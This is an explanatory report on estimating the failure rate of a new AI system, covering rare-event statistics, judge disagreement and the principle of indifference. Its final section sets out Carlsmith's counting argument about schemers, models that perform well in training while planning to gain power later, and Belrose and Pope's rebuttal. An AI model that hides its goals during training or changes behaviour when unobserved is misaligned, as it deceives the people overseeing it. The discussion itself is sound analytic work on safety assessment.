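# Estimating the failure rate of a new AI system: assumed symmetry, observed frequency and rare-event statistics

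## What a failure rate is, and why a new system makes it hard to know

The failure rate of an AI system is the probability that one use of it ends in harm. Developers need an estimate before release to decide whether a chatbot or a coding agent is safe enough to offer to the public, and regulators and insurers need one to check that decision. For many older hazards, the estimate comes from records. An insurer can use decades of claims to estimate how often houses burn, for example. A new AI system has no such history. One way to estimate its failure rate is to assign each possible outcome the same probability where no evidence favours any of them, a rule known as the principle of indifference. The other is to test the system many times and count the failures, which works well for common failures but badly for rare ones.

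In this report, a failure is an output or action that meets a stated definition of harm, which has to specify the harms that count. A trial is one occasion on which the system could fail. It can be a single response, a whole conversation, or an agent run, in which the system uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. The failure rate, p, is the probability that one trial from a stated distribution of uses ends in failure. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the broader definition common in engineering, under which a system fails whenever it departs from specified or expected behaviour. A wrong date in a history answer is a failure by that standard, but in this report it is a failure only if it meets the stated definition of harm.

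### Distribution, unit and judge

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, start with a distribution of inputs, P, which is the mix of tasks and prompts that the system will receive in use. For each input, the system produces an output, which may be one response or the full log of an agent's session. A function returns 1 if the output contains a failure and 0 if it does not, and the failure rate is the probability of a 1. This rate changes with the mix of inputs, the length of what counts as one output and the scoring function, even if the system stays the same.

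A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same input can lead to a harmless answer on one occasion and a harmful one on the next. Each input x has its own per-query failure probability, q(x), and the failure rate is the average of these over the mix of inputs:

p = Σ P(x) q(x)

If one conversation in 10,000 contains a request that gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, and no other conversation goes wrong, the failure rate p is 1 in a million. If the share of conversations with such a request doubles, p doubles too.

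Testing one answer per input can badly understate how many inputs carry some risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer, but with 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% got at least one. Neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary use, because every request was harmful by design. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) similarly cautions that its error rates do not represent average traffic, because the company picked test conversations with a high chance of drawing a bad response.

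The unit matters as much. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, against 0.01% of messages. The two rates describe the same traffic but differ sevenfold, though they measure a kind of conversation rather than failure. Engineers choose the unit to suit the system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses the probability of failure per demand for systems that act only when called on, and the probability of a fatal event per mile for self-driving cars. Bloomfield and Rushby put fatal accidents on American roads at a little over ten per billion miles, which is about three per ten million hours at an average of 30 miles an hour.

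The measured failure rate also depends on the judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under attack, and the failure rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Human labellers found 48 harmful responses, or 4.6%. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 58, or 5.6%, which is close to the human figure, but only 13 of those were among the 48 the labellers found, so it missed the other 35. Moving the cutoff on one five-point scale changed the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. In *MUSE* (2026), two language models judged the same 190 turns of conversation. One found that the system under test had complied with harmful requests in 12.1% of the turns, and the other found 4.7%.

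The choice of judge can even reverse a comparison between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that, under a rule-based judge, succeeded on 24% of attempts against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, the figures were 64% and 36%. The models are old, but the problem doesn't depend on their age. Experts don't provide a fixed standard either, as the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. When failures are rare, even small errors by the judge can badly distort the estimated failure rate. If one conversation in a million is a true failure, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 raises about 100 false alarms for every real failure.

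### From a rate to a number of failures

Suppose a developer has tested an assistant in 3,000 conversations and found no harmful output. The developer is about to release it to users who will hold one million conversations a day with it. Each conversation counts as one trial. Assume for now that the test conversations came from the same distribution as the real ones and that the judge who checked them for harmful output made no mistakes.

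If every trial has the same failure rate p and the trials are independent, the number of failures in n trials follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k failures is

C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. The expected number of failures is np. The chance that every trial passes is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

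If the assistant's failure rate is 1 in a million, it fails about once a day on average. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is 63%, and the chance of two or more is roughly one in four. Angell and colleagues use the same numbers in a footnote and approximate the chance of at least one failure by np, which here equals 1. That approximation is accurate only when np is far below 1. Over a week, the chance of at least one failure is 99.9%.

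| Failure rate per conversation | Chance that 3,000 test conversations show no failure | Expected failures per day at one million conversations | Chance of at least one failure in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 99.7% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.97% | 0.1 | 10% |

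An assistant that would harm someone in 100 conversations a day has about a 75% chance of passing this test without a failure. The test barely distinguishes between the last three rows, although the number of harmful conversations per day differs by a factor of 100.

The independence assumption affects some of these figures more than others. If a prompt circulates online and many users try it on the same afternoon, their conversations fail together. The expected number of failures is still np, because expected values add whether or not the trials are independent. But the failures cluster, so more days have none and a few have a great many.

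### The record of earlier versions

Most new assistants replace a version that people have already used for months, but the old version's failure rate may not apply to the new one. OpenAI scored the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. The share of responses that complied with the company's desired behaviour rose from 27% to 92%. This was a deliberate improvement, but it still meant that the August figure was a very poor estimate for the October model.

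Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how little a general belief in improvement buys. Suppose an assessor knows that the old system fails with probability p_A and is confident to degree c that the new one is no worse. If the assessor knows nothing else, the expected failure rate of the new system can be as high as

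1 − (1 − p_A)c

With p_A at 1 in a million and c at 90%, the limit is about 10%. The old system's excellent record barely affects this limit, because the assessor has left a 10% chance that the new system is worse, without restricting how much worse it could be. Even total certainty that the new system is no worse would only lower the limit to p_A. This is a worst case before any testing. A few dozen conversations would rule out an assistant that fails every time, but not one that fails once in 10,000.

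Repairs raise the same difficulty. A developer who finds a failure in testing may fix the fault, discard the earlier results and start counting again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing.

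Even when a new AI system has no track record, there are usually data from related systems, but the relevance of those data is a matter of judgement.

### Knight's three kinds of probability

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished three situations in which people state a probability. In the first, a priori probability, they can calculate it from equally likely cases, as with the chance of rolling a six on a perfect die. In the second, statistical probability, they can't calculate it this way and have to count. An insurer, for example, finds the chance that a building will burn by counting fires among buildings that are similar enough to group, though never fully alike. In the third, which Knight called estimates, there is no adequate class of similar cases to count. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory faces a nearly unique decision,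 but still forms an opinion and even judges how reliable that opinion is. Knight later used "risk" only for what can be measured and "uncertainty" for what cannot, which is the origin of the phrase "Knightian uncertainty".

He saw every gradation between a well-sorted group of fire risks and a wholly unique judgement. He also held that counting is never enough by itself, because confidence that past proportions will continue rests on a prior judgement that whatever differs from case to case is indeterminate, with no hidden cause pushing the results one way.

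A new model's failure rate does not fit neatly into any one of the three. For a fixed input, a language model assigns a definite probability to every possible output, so the per-query failure probability has an exact value, as the chance of rolling a six does. But nobody can list all the harmful outputs and add up their probabilities, so in practice people find the value by sampling, which makes it statistical. The same is true of the failure rate in a test that draws its inputs at random from a fixed collection. The rate in next month's use also depends on what users will ask and how closely they resemble the people whose inputs were used in the test, so the developer's position is much closer to that of the manufacturer with the factory. The 3,000 clean conversations are statistical evidence, but applying them to the million a day also requires an estimate.

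Knight's uncertainty concerns events that people can list but cannot assign probabilities to. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that with the most advanced AI, nobody can even list the relevant events. This seems right for large-scale catastrophes. It is a weaker objection to estimating a failure rate per conversation, because a judge can often recognise and count a harmful output that nobody predicted. But the objection still applies to harms that leave no mark in the transcript, because a judge who reads only the transcript cannot count them.

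### Confidence in a procedure, belief about a rate

People report the result of a test in two different ways, and the wording can be almost identical.

A confidence level describes how reliable a testing procedure is over repeated use. Suppose a developer adopts the rule "if 3,000 conversations show no failure, declare the rate to be below 1 in 1,000". If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a test shows no failures only 5% of the time, and at higher rates even less often. The rule therefore produces a false declaration in at most 5% of tests, whatever the true rate, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000 after a test with no failures. The method of Li and colleagues offers the same type of guarantee for the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure not yet seen. It gives an upper bound on that probability, which a developer can check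 after every trial, stopping once it falls below a chosen threshold. At 95% confidence, the true probability is below the threshold when testing stops in at least 95% of runs of the whole procedure.

A degree of belief is an assessor's judgment about the rate itself. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that a model produces inaccurate information between 25% and 50%, instead of asserting that it is 40%. The range expresses the evaluator's belief given what they know, so someone with different knowledge could reasonably give a different range.

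An assessor who reasons with degrees of belief starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the test. After the test, the assessor raises or lowers the probability of each rate according to how likely the results would be at that rate. The updated distribution is the posterior. For example, an assessor might think the assistant's failure rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, with equal probability. The chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 conversations is 0.050 at the first rate and 0.997 at the second. After such a test, the assessor's probability for the higher rate falls from 50% to 0.050 / (0.050 + 0.997), or just under 5%. An assessor who started at 90% would end at 31%. Both could report, with 95% confidence, a rate below 1 in 1,000, but the second would still think there was a 31% chance that the report was false.

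People use the word "confidence" in more than one kind of statement. Bloomfield and Rushby use it to mean a degree of belief, so being 95% confident in a system's assurance means believing there is a 5% chance that the system contains faults.

Choosing a prior for a new system is hard. Littlewood and colleagues show that the old version's record, an obvious source, can mislead even an assessor who is certain that the new version is better. Suppose that, as far as anyone could tell, the old system was equally likely to have a failure rate of zero or 1 in 100. For the new system, the equally likely rates are zero and 1 in 2,000. An assessor who uses the old distribution and sees 3,000 conversations without a failure will conclude that the assistant almost certainly never fails, because a system that fails once in 100 conversations would almost certainly have failed by then. But a system that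 fails once in 2,000 has a 22% chance of producing no failures in 3,000 conversations. With the correct prior, the assessor would still give that rate a probability of 18% and should expect about 90 failures a day.

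## Probability from equally likely cases

An assessor with no record to work from can try to reason out a prior by listing the possible cases and giving each the same probability. The method comes from gambling. Two dice can land in 36 ways, of which six add up to seven and one adds up to two, so a seven is six times as likely as a two. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace extended this kind of counting to questions far from the gaming table. His rule, which philosophers call the classical definition of probability, is

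P(event) = number of favourable cases / number of possible cases

Laplace's definition of probability applies only if all the cases are equally possible. He considered cases equally possible if people are "equally undecided" about them. *Problems for Probability*, by the philosopher John Norton, traces the later trouble with the definition to this test, because being undecided is a weaker condition than anything a dice player relies on.

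In *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) gave the rule behind Laplace's test its modern name, the principle of indifference. As he stated it, if a person knows of no reason to assert one of several alternatives rather than another, the alternatives are equally probable relative to that person's knowledge. If exactly one of n such alternatives must be true, each has probability 1/n.

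### Balanced dice and missing information

A die's equal probabilities have a physical explanation. The faces are the same size, the weight is centred, and a vigorous throw turns the die over so many times that tiny differences in the throw decide which face lands on top. Keynes reports a similar case that Henri Poincaré worked out, for a wheel with many narrow compartments that alternate between black and white. The wheel may be more likely to stop in some regions than in others. But if the probability of stopping changes smoothly around the wheel, each black compartment has nearly the same probability as the white one beside it, so the totals for the two colours are almost equal.

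When we treat cases as equally likely out of ignorance, no such mechanism makes them so. Norton gives the example of two coins on display. Someone who knows nothing about how they got there has no reason to favour any of the four arrangements of heads and tails, so the principle gives each a probability of 1/4, as for two tossed coins. But if a collector laid them out, very likely one shows heads and the other tails, so that both sides can be seen. *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton, 2008) separates the two kinds of symmetry. In a physical symmetry, every fact that favours one outcome has a counterpart that favours each of the others. In a symmetry of ignorance, nobody knows of a fact that favours one outcome over the others, though there may be one.

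A language model picks each word using a random number generator that, like a fair die, is built to make every value equally likely. But the model has learned in training to divide the generator's range very unequally among the possible words. Nothing in this mechanism makes harmful and harmless answers equally likely.

The die's probability of 1/6 depends on experience as well as reason, because someone has to find out that the die is balanced by measuring it, rolling it or trusting a manufacturer whose earlier dice rolled true. In Keynes's example, a person who draws balls from an urn assumes that colour has no effect on which ball comes out. If the black balls are iron, the white ones are tin and the person draws with a magnet, colour matters a great deal. Before applying the principle, someone has to judge which known differences are irrelevant, and for physical objects that judgement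 rests on experience of how they behave.

Buffon's needle is the best case for finding probabilities by pure reasoning. Suppose someone drops a needle on a floor with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. In the eighteenth century, Buffon assumed that all angles and all distances from the nearest line were equally likely, and calculated that the needle would cross a line with probability 1/π, or about 32%. People have since run the experiment several times, with results very close to his. Bas van Fraassen, in *Indifference*, a chapter of his 1989 book on laws and symmetry, calls this a marvellous example but insists that the agreement was not guaranteed. Someone who lined the needle up with the lines before dropping it would get a different frequency, and anyone who did not know this would still calculate 32%.

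### How the list of cases changes the answer

Suppose we know only that a new assistant's next conversation will either end in failure or not. With two cases and no reason to favour either, the probability of failure is 1/2. A reviewer then divides failure into nine kinds, such as dangerous instructions and leaks of private data. Now there are ten cases, nine of them failures, so the probability is 9/10. If the reviewer had instead kept failure as one case and divided non-failure into nine, it would be 1/10. The assistant is the same each time, but the probability depends on how finely the reviewer divides failure and non-failure. The same difficulty affects counting arguments about a trained model's likely goals.

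This is known as the partition problem, and Keynes illustrated it with a book of unknown colour. Treating "red" and "not red" as equally likely gives red a probability of 1/2, but the same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue, and the three add up to more than 1. In another example, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. Treating the three as equally likely gives France a probability of 1/3, but grouping Ireland and Great Britain as "the British Isles" raises it to 1/2. Keynes did not accept that the number of names for parts of a region is evidence about how many people live there.

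The choice of cases can also determine whether testing is informative. Suppose an urn contains black and white balls in unknown proportion. One could treat every proportion as equally likely, or every arrangement of colours over the individual balls. If every arrangement is equally likely, each ball is black or white with probability 1/2 whatever the others are, so the balls already drawn give no information about the rest. Keynes thought that only the arrangements should be treated as equally likely, because some proportions can arise in more ways than others. With four balls, for example, there are six ways to have two black and four ways to have one.

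But if every arrangement of the balls is equally likely, we learn nothing about the remaining balls by drawing some of them. The same is true of 3,001 conversations that each pass or fail. If every pattern of passes and failures is equally likely, the probability that the last conversation fails is still 1/2 after 3,000 passes. Treating every total number of failures as equally likely does allow learning, and leads to Laplace's rule of succession. An assessor who wants to learn from tests must therefore reject the version of indifference that Keynes defended, and needs a reason other than indifference for doing so.

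People have also treated events as independent because they knew of no connection between them. Van Fraassen describes how Daniel Bernoulli did this with the planets in the 1730s. The orbits of the six planets then known all lie within 7.5 degrees of the sun's equator, out of a possible 90. Bernoulli gave each planet a 1/12 chance of doing so, multiplied the six chances together and got about 3 in 10 million. Buffon compared the orbits with one another, allowed for direction and got about 1 in 10 million. Both concluded that the planets had a common origin, which means that the independence they had assumed was false.

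The same multiplication is risky for an AI system with two safeguards, because not knowing of a connection between their errors is no evidence that the errors are independent. Suppose the model wrongly complies with 1 in 100 harmful requests, and a separate filter misses 1 in 100 harmful answers. If the errors are independent, 1 in 10,000 harmful requests leads to a harmful answer that reaches the user. If the same disguises work against both the model and the filter, the figure could be as high as 1 in 100.

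### Cubes and chords

When two coins are tossed, "no heads, one head, two heads" is a poor list of cases to count, because "one head" can happen in two ways. Splitting that case gives the four finest cases (HH, HT, TH and TT), which are the right ones to count. Quantities such as length have no finest cases, because any interval splits into smaller ones. A natural substitute is the uniform distribution, which gives equal intervals equal probability, but which intervals are equal depends on how people measure the quantity.

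Van Fraassen makes the point with a factory that produces iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If all lengths up to 2 cm are equally likely, the probability that a cube's edge is no longer than 1 cm is 1/2. But the same cubes have faces of up to 4 square cm, and an edge of 1 cm means a face of 1 square cm, so if all areas are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. Their volumes run up to 8 cubic cm, and if all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8. The three descriptions of the factory are logically equivalent.

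The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a series of such paradoxes at the end of the nineteenth century. The best known concerns a chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle. The problem is to find the probability that a chord drawn at random is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

- If one end is fixed and the other is equally likely to be anywhere on the circumference, the chord is longer when the other end falls in the middle third, so the probability is 1/3.
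- If the chord's distance from the centre is equally likely to be anything from zero to the radius, the chord is longer when that distance is under half the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- If the chord's midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle, the chord is longer when the midpoint lies in an inner circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

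Bertrand's own verdict was that none of the three answers is wrong, none is correct, and the question is badly posed.

### A failure rate on three scales

The problem with the cubes also arises for a failure rate p. An assessor can describe how often the assistant fails using p, the logarithm of p (which treats each factor of ten as an equal step), or 1/p (the average number of conversations per failure). The table shows the results of applying a uniform distribution to each of these quantities, with p between 1 in a million and 1.

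| | Uniform over p | Uniform over log p | Uniform over 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that p is below 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Chance that p is below 1 in 100,000 | 0.0009% | 17% | 90% |
| Chance that p is above 1 in 10 | 90% | 17% | 0.0009% |
| Expected failures in one million conversations | 500,000 | 72,000 | 14 |

So before any testing, an assessor who claims to know nothing can be almost certain that the assistant fails more than once in 1,000 conversations, be almost certain that it doesn't, or consider both equally likely. The answer also depends on the unit of the trial. Suppose that each conversation has ten responses that fail independently at the same rate. A uniform distribution over the failure rate per response gives a 0.01% chance that the rate per conversation is below 1 in 1,000, compared with 0.1% for a uniform distribution over the rate per conversation.

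The 50% in the middle column depends on the lower limit, even though that column looks the most sensible. If p can go down to 1 in a billion, the chance that it is below 1 in 1,000 rises to 67%, and with a limit of 1 in a trillion it is 75%. The limit has to be above zero, or the distribution can't add up to 1. Someone who prefers the log scale because the failure rates of real products range over many powers of ten is relying on statistical evidence about other products, not on ignorance.

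### The argument for indifference and its critics

In spite of these results, the argument for the principle is hard to dismiss. It has three premises:

1. Beliefs should follow reasons, so a person whose reasons don't distinguish between two possibilities should believe in them equally.
2. The available evidence gives no reason to favour any of the listed cases over another.
3. Degrees of belief are probabilities, which add up across mutually exclusive cases to a total of 1.

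It follows that each of n cases has probability 1/n.

Keynes objected that having no grounds for unequal probabilities doesn't justify the principle of indifference in treating them as equal. That inference would be plausible if any two probabilities had to be either equal or unequal, but he held that some can't be compared at all. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, makes a related objection using the distinction between risk and uncertainty. In his view, people start out uncertain, and being in a position to treat something as a risk is an achievement, but the principle would put anyone who knows nothing in that position.

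Norton accepts that people with no reason to distinguish two possibilities should believe in them equally, which he regards as close to a platitude, but he rejects the premise that beliefs must be probabilities. In his account, someone in complete ignorance has the same degree of belief, I, in every statement that could be either true or false. The statements "the assistant will leak private data" and "the assistant will fail in some way" both get I, although one includes the other. This isn't a contradiction, because I does not add up as probabilities do. That is a serious drawback for an assessor, who can't multiply I by a million conversations to get an expected number of failures. Norton says that the usual Bayesian updating doesn't work on I either, so the assessor couldn't use 3,000 clean conversations to revise it that way.

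Norton supports this with a proof that no probability distribution suits a quantity x about which someone knows only that it lies between 0 and 1. The quantities 1 − x and 1 − √(2x − x²) also lie between 0 and 1, and applying either formula twice gives back x. Someone who knew only the range could therefore not tell x from either transformed quantity, and should use the same distribution for all three. Under the first formula, the chance that x is below 0.1 equals the chance that x is above 0.9. Under the second, it equals the chance that x is above about 0.56. The chance that x lies between about 0.56 and 0.9 must therefore be zero. Repeating the argument with starting points other than 0.1 gives zero probability to the rest of the range, although x must lie somewhere in it.

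The proof is less damaging when we know that p is a failure rate than when we know nothing about p. We then know that p and 1 − p mean different things, and the formula with the square root corresponds to nothing that engineers measure. But engineers do measure 1/p, so the columns of the table still differ.

### Keynes's indivisible alternatives

Keynes wanted to repair the principle, so he required the relevant evidence to be symmetrical between the alternatives and ruled out any alternative that people know they can split into smaller ones of the same form. "Not red" fails because it includes "black" and "blue". Countries qualify if none of those counted contains two others. The faces of a die also qualify, so the repaired principle covers the gambling cases that the classical definition was built on, but it covers little else. Broad (1922), reviewing the book, noted that on this view only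 comparatively rare cases have measurable probabilities, mainly games of chance and the balls-in-a-bag problems that mathematicians set.

"The assistant fails" is divisible, so Keynes's rule excludes both the 1/2 and the 9/10. But a language model does have indivisible cases, because its vocabulary is finite and its responses have a maximum length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 fragments. Assigning each the same probability would give a definite failure rate, but it would be the rate for a machine that types at random and produces almost nothing but gibberish. Keynes's requirement of symmetrical evidence also excludes these equal probabilities, because we know that developers train models to make some responses much more likely than others.

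Continuous quantities gave Keynes more trouble. He allowed the principle for a line cut into equal lengths. Ramsey (1922), in *Mr Keynes on Probability*, judged Keynes's repair of the principle unsuccessful, arguing that if this example meets the conditions, so do analogous cases. An assessor estimating a failure rate p can cut the range of p into 1,000 equal intervals, or the range of log p into six, and both sets of numbered intervals satisfy Keynes's rule equally well.

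### Jaynes's transformation groups

The physicist E. T. Jaynes shifted attention from the cases to the problem as a whole. In his method an assessor looks for transformations, such as a change of units, that turn the problem into an equivalent one, and requires the distribution to stay the same under all of them. For n cases that differ only in their labels, swapping labels must make no difference, which gives 1/n again. For a positive quantity t with no natural unit, the density f must satisfy

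q f(qt) = f(t) for every positive number q

and the only solution is f(t) = constant / t, which is the log-uniform distribution.

This resolves several of the paradoxes. In the cube factory, van Fraassen shows that a log-uniform distribution gives a 63% chance that an edge between 1 and 3 cm is at most 2 cm, and the same chance that a face area between 1 and 9 square cm is at most 4 square cm. Jaynes also found a single answer to Bertrand's problem, 1/2, by requiring that it not depend on the size or position of the circle. The answer to Buffon's needle also depends on such a requirement. If an assessor assumes a uniform distribution over how far the needle extends towards the line, instead of over its angle, the chance of a crossing falls from 32% to 25%. Only the uniform distribution over angles stays uniform when someone turns the floor, so it is the right choice if the direction of the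 lines is irrelevant.

Van Fraassen recounts a case, found by Peter Milne, in which the method gives contradictory answers. A glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. The chance that at least half of the mixture is water is 27% if the proportion of water has a log-uniform distribution, but 50% if the ratio of wine to water does. Jaynes had conceded in 1973 that this problem leaves so much open that no distribution can satisfy every symmetry. Norton notes that Jaynes's final book omits this admission, although he had found no solution.

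For a failure rate between 10% and 90%, the figures are the same as for the glass, with failed conversations in place of water. This conflict nearly disappears for rare failures, because one failure per 1,000 conversations means one failure per 999 successes, and the two ratios are almost equal. Jaynes's argument also suits a failure rate per hour quite well, since it makes no important difference whether engineers count in hours or minutes. It suits a probability per conversation less well, because a probability can't exceed 1 and multiplying it by ten may give an impossible value. Even if the assessor accepts the log-uniform shape, the symmetry doesn't supply the lower limit needed to calculate a number.

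### White and the evidence for symmetry

In *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence*, the philosopher Roger White defends the principle by blaming the paradoxes on the judgement that the evidence is symmetrical. His example is a square of unknown size, but the reasoning also works for a failure rate, p. Suppose the evidence supports "p is below 1 in 1,000" exactly as well as "p is above 1 in 1,000", as it does on the log scale. Suppose it also supports each of 1,000 equal slices of p's range equally well, as it does on the ordinary scale. The lowest slice then has as much support as the other 999 together, and as much as the slice next to it. So the evidence supports that neighbouring slice alone exactly as well as the 999 slices that include it.

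White considers this absurd, and the derivation uses neither probabilities nor the principle of indifference. One of the symmetry judgements must therefore be false, whether or not one accepts the principle. The reply is strong, but it assumes that a whole group must have more support than one of its members. Norton denies this for complete ignorance, where he gives both the same value, I. He also describes a third position, developed by the philosopher Ben Eva, in which the group has more support than each member but the members are not comparable with one another.

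Wilcox (2019), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, relies on the intuition that confidence in any one outcome should fall when more outcomes are added to the list. That seems right for a lottery that sells more tickets, but it is much less clear for an assistant whose failures someone has merely sorted into nine kinds. Hawthorne, Landes, Wallmann and Williamson have tried to derive the principle of indifference from the Principal Principle, a widely accepted rule that people should match their beliefs to known objective chances. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) disputes that derivation.

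White's defence preserves the principle for cases where the evidence really is symmetrical, such as a die known to be balanced. For the assistant's failure rate, it shows that at most one of the table's three columns can be right, but not which one, if any. To defend one of them, an assessor would need evidence from the records of similar systems about how their failure rates vary.

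## Counting arguments about how trained models will behave

In AI safety, people have applied something like the assumption of equally likely cases mainly to training. Developers start with a neural network whose parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, have random values. They then use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the network's score on its training tasks. Many settings of the parameters would score equally well in training but behave differently afterwards. According to the counting argument, far more of these settings lead to bad behaviour than good, so a trained model will probably misbehave. The resulting probability applies to each training run rather than each conversation.

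### Carlsmith's argument

The fullest statement of the argument comes from Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*. A schemer, as he uses the word, is a model that scores well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. His example is a model that developers reward for collecting gold coins. The argument has four steps:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It has to value gold coins, the reward itself, or something that nearly always comes with gold coins.
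2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, making staples or spreading happiness. Whatever the goal, collecting coins now helps the model to get through training and pursue the goal later.
3. In this sense, more of the possible high-scoring models are schemers than are not.
4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect gradient descent to produce a schemer.

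The second step assumes that scheming is a good strategy. For that to be true, the model's goal would have to survive further training, and the model or a successor with similar goals would later have to gain enough power to make the wait worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks neither is obvious. He also assumes from the start that the model has goals and plans how to achieve them.

The move from step 3 to step 4 uses the principle of indifference. Carlsmith calls this version the strict counting argument and gives it less weight than a looser one, because training may favour one kind of model over another. He compares it to predicting where Bob will eat in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If every restaurant is equally likely, Chinese food is ten times as likely as Mexican. The partition problem arises again here, because Bob may well choose the cuisine first, and someone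 who doesn't know his taste might then give the cuisines roughly equal probabilities.

Training might avoid schemer-like goals even if they vastly outnumber other goals. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals, about 10³⁰, for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of goals still in contention, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. He made up the ratio, but the example shows why a count of goals is uninformative without some idea of how strongly training selects among them.

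The looser version, which Carlsmith calls the hazy counting argument, is that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good account of why training would avoid all of them. The number of goals still matters somewhat. Carlsmith would not give similar weight to the possibility of a model that scores well because it wants its developers to get raises, since that requires one particular goal.

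He admits that the hazy argument is unprincipled. The count doesn't produce a probability of scheming. His overall estimate, for models that have goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme, is roughly 25%. He describes it as a number from his gut, and it reflects his other arguments as well as this one.

### The same count applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction about ordinary neural networks. A network overfits when it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. A network that does well on new examples has to compute a fairly specific function, while an overfitting network can do almost anything outside the training set. There are therefore more ways to overfit, so by the strict argument we should expect gradient descent to produce networks that overfit.

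One example is a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. Requiring correct answers to the 992 training problems removes only about 4,300 of those digits. Of the remaining assignments, roughly 1 in 10 to the power of 185 million gets more than half of the other problems right. Yet networks trained on these problems do learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

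The prediction fails because equal probabilities for all these assignments make learning impossible, as with Keynes's urn.

Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that networks can represent the bad functions, which rules out defending the counting argument by saying they can't. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately rewarded networks for doing badly on data outside the training set. These "poisoned" networks classified the training examples almost perfectly but got less than 53% right on a test where guessing would get 50%. Networks trained by ordinary gradient descent got 98.5% right on the same test, although the bad networks lay close to the path that training took.

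Belrose and Pope apply the objection to the hazy argument as well, because there also seem to be many ways to overfit. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, 250 times lower than Carlsmith's figure. Their comparison with overfitting is a strong reason to reject equal weights, but it doesn't support so low a number by itself. Testing a network on new examples reveals overfitting, but a schemer would do well on those too, so the good test results of ordinary networks are much weaker evidence against scheming. Belrose and Pope therefore also rely on claims about which functions networks learn easily. They argue, for example, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it was no longer being tested.

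Belrose and Pope also question whether goals are the right things to count. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes applying indifference only to whatever explains everything else. If a model had a separate slot for its goal, and that goal drove all its behaviour, this rule might allow a count of goals but not of behaviours. It would then rule out the argument about overfitting but not the one about scheming. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce such a slot, and that a model's "goal" is only a summary of how it behaves.

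In a comment under their essay, Carlsmith asked what should replace the principle of indifference. He gave the example of a town of 1,000 people, one of whom is a murderer. If nothing else is known, it is tempting to give each resident about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the murderer, even though no random process chose the murderer. He wanted an account of such cases that would explain why similar reasoning fails for schemers.

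### Weighting the cases by simplicity

The main reply to Belrose and Pope is that a count should give some models more weight than others. If each possible model m has weight w(m), then

P(schemer, given a high score) = total weight of high-scoring schemers / total weight of all high-scoring models

A measure is a rule that assigns a weight to every set of cases, and a bare count is the measure that gives each case the same weight. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that his argument needs a measure, since there seem to be infinitely many possible goals. Stating the measure replaces a vague appeal to ignorance with an assumption that others can examine and sometimes test, though the assumption may still be wrong.

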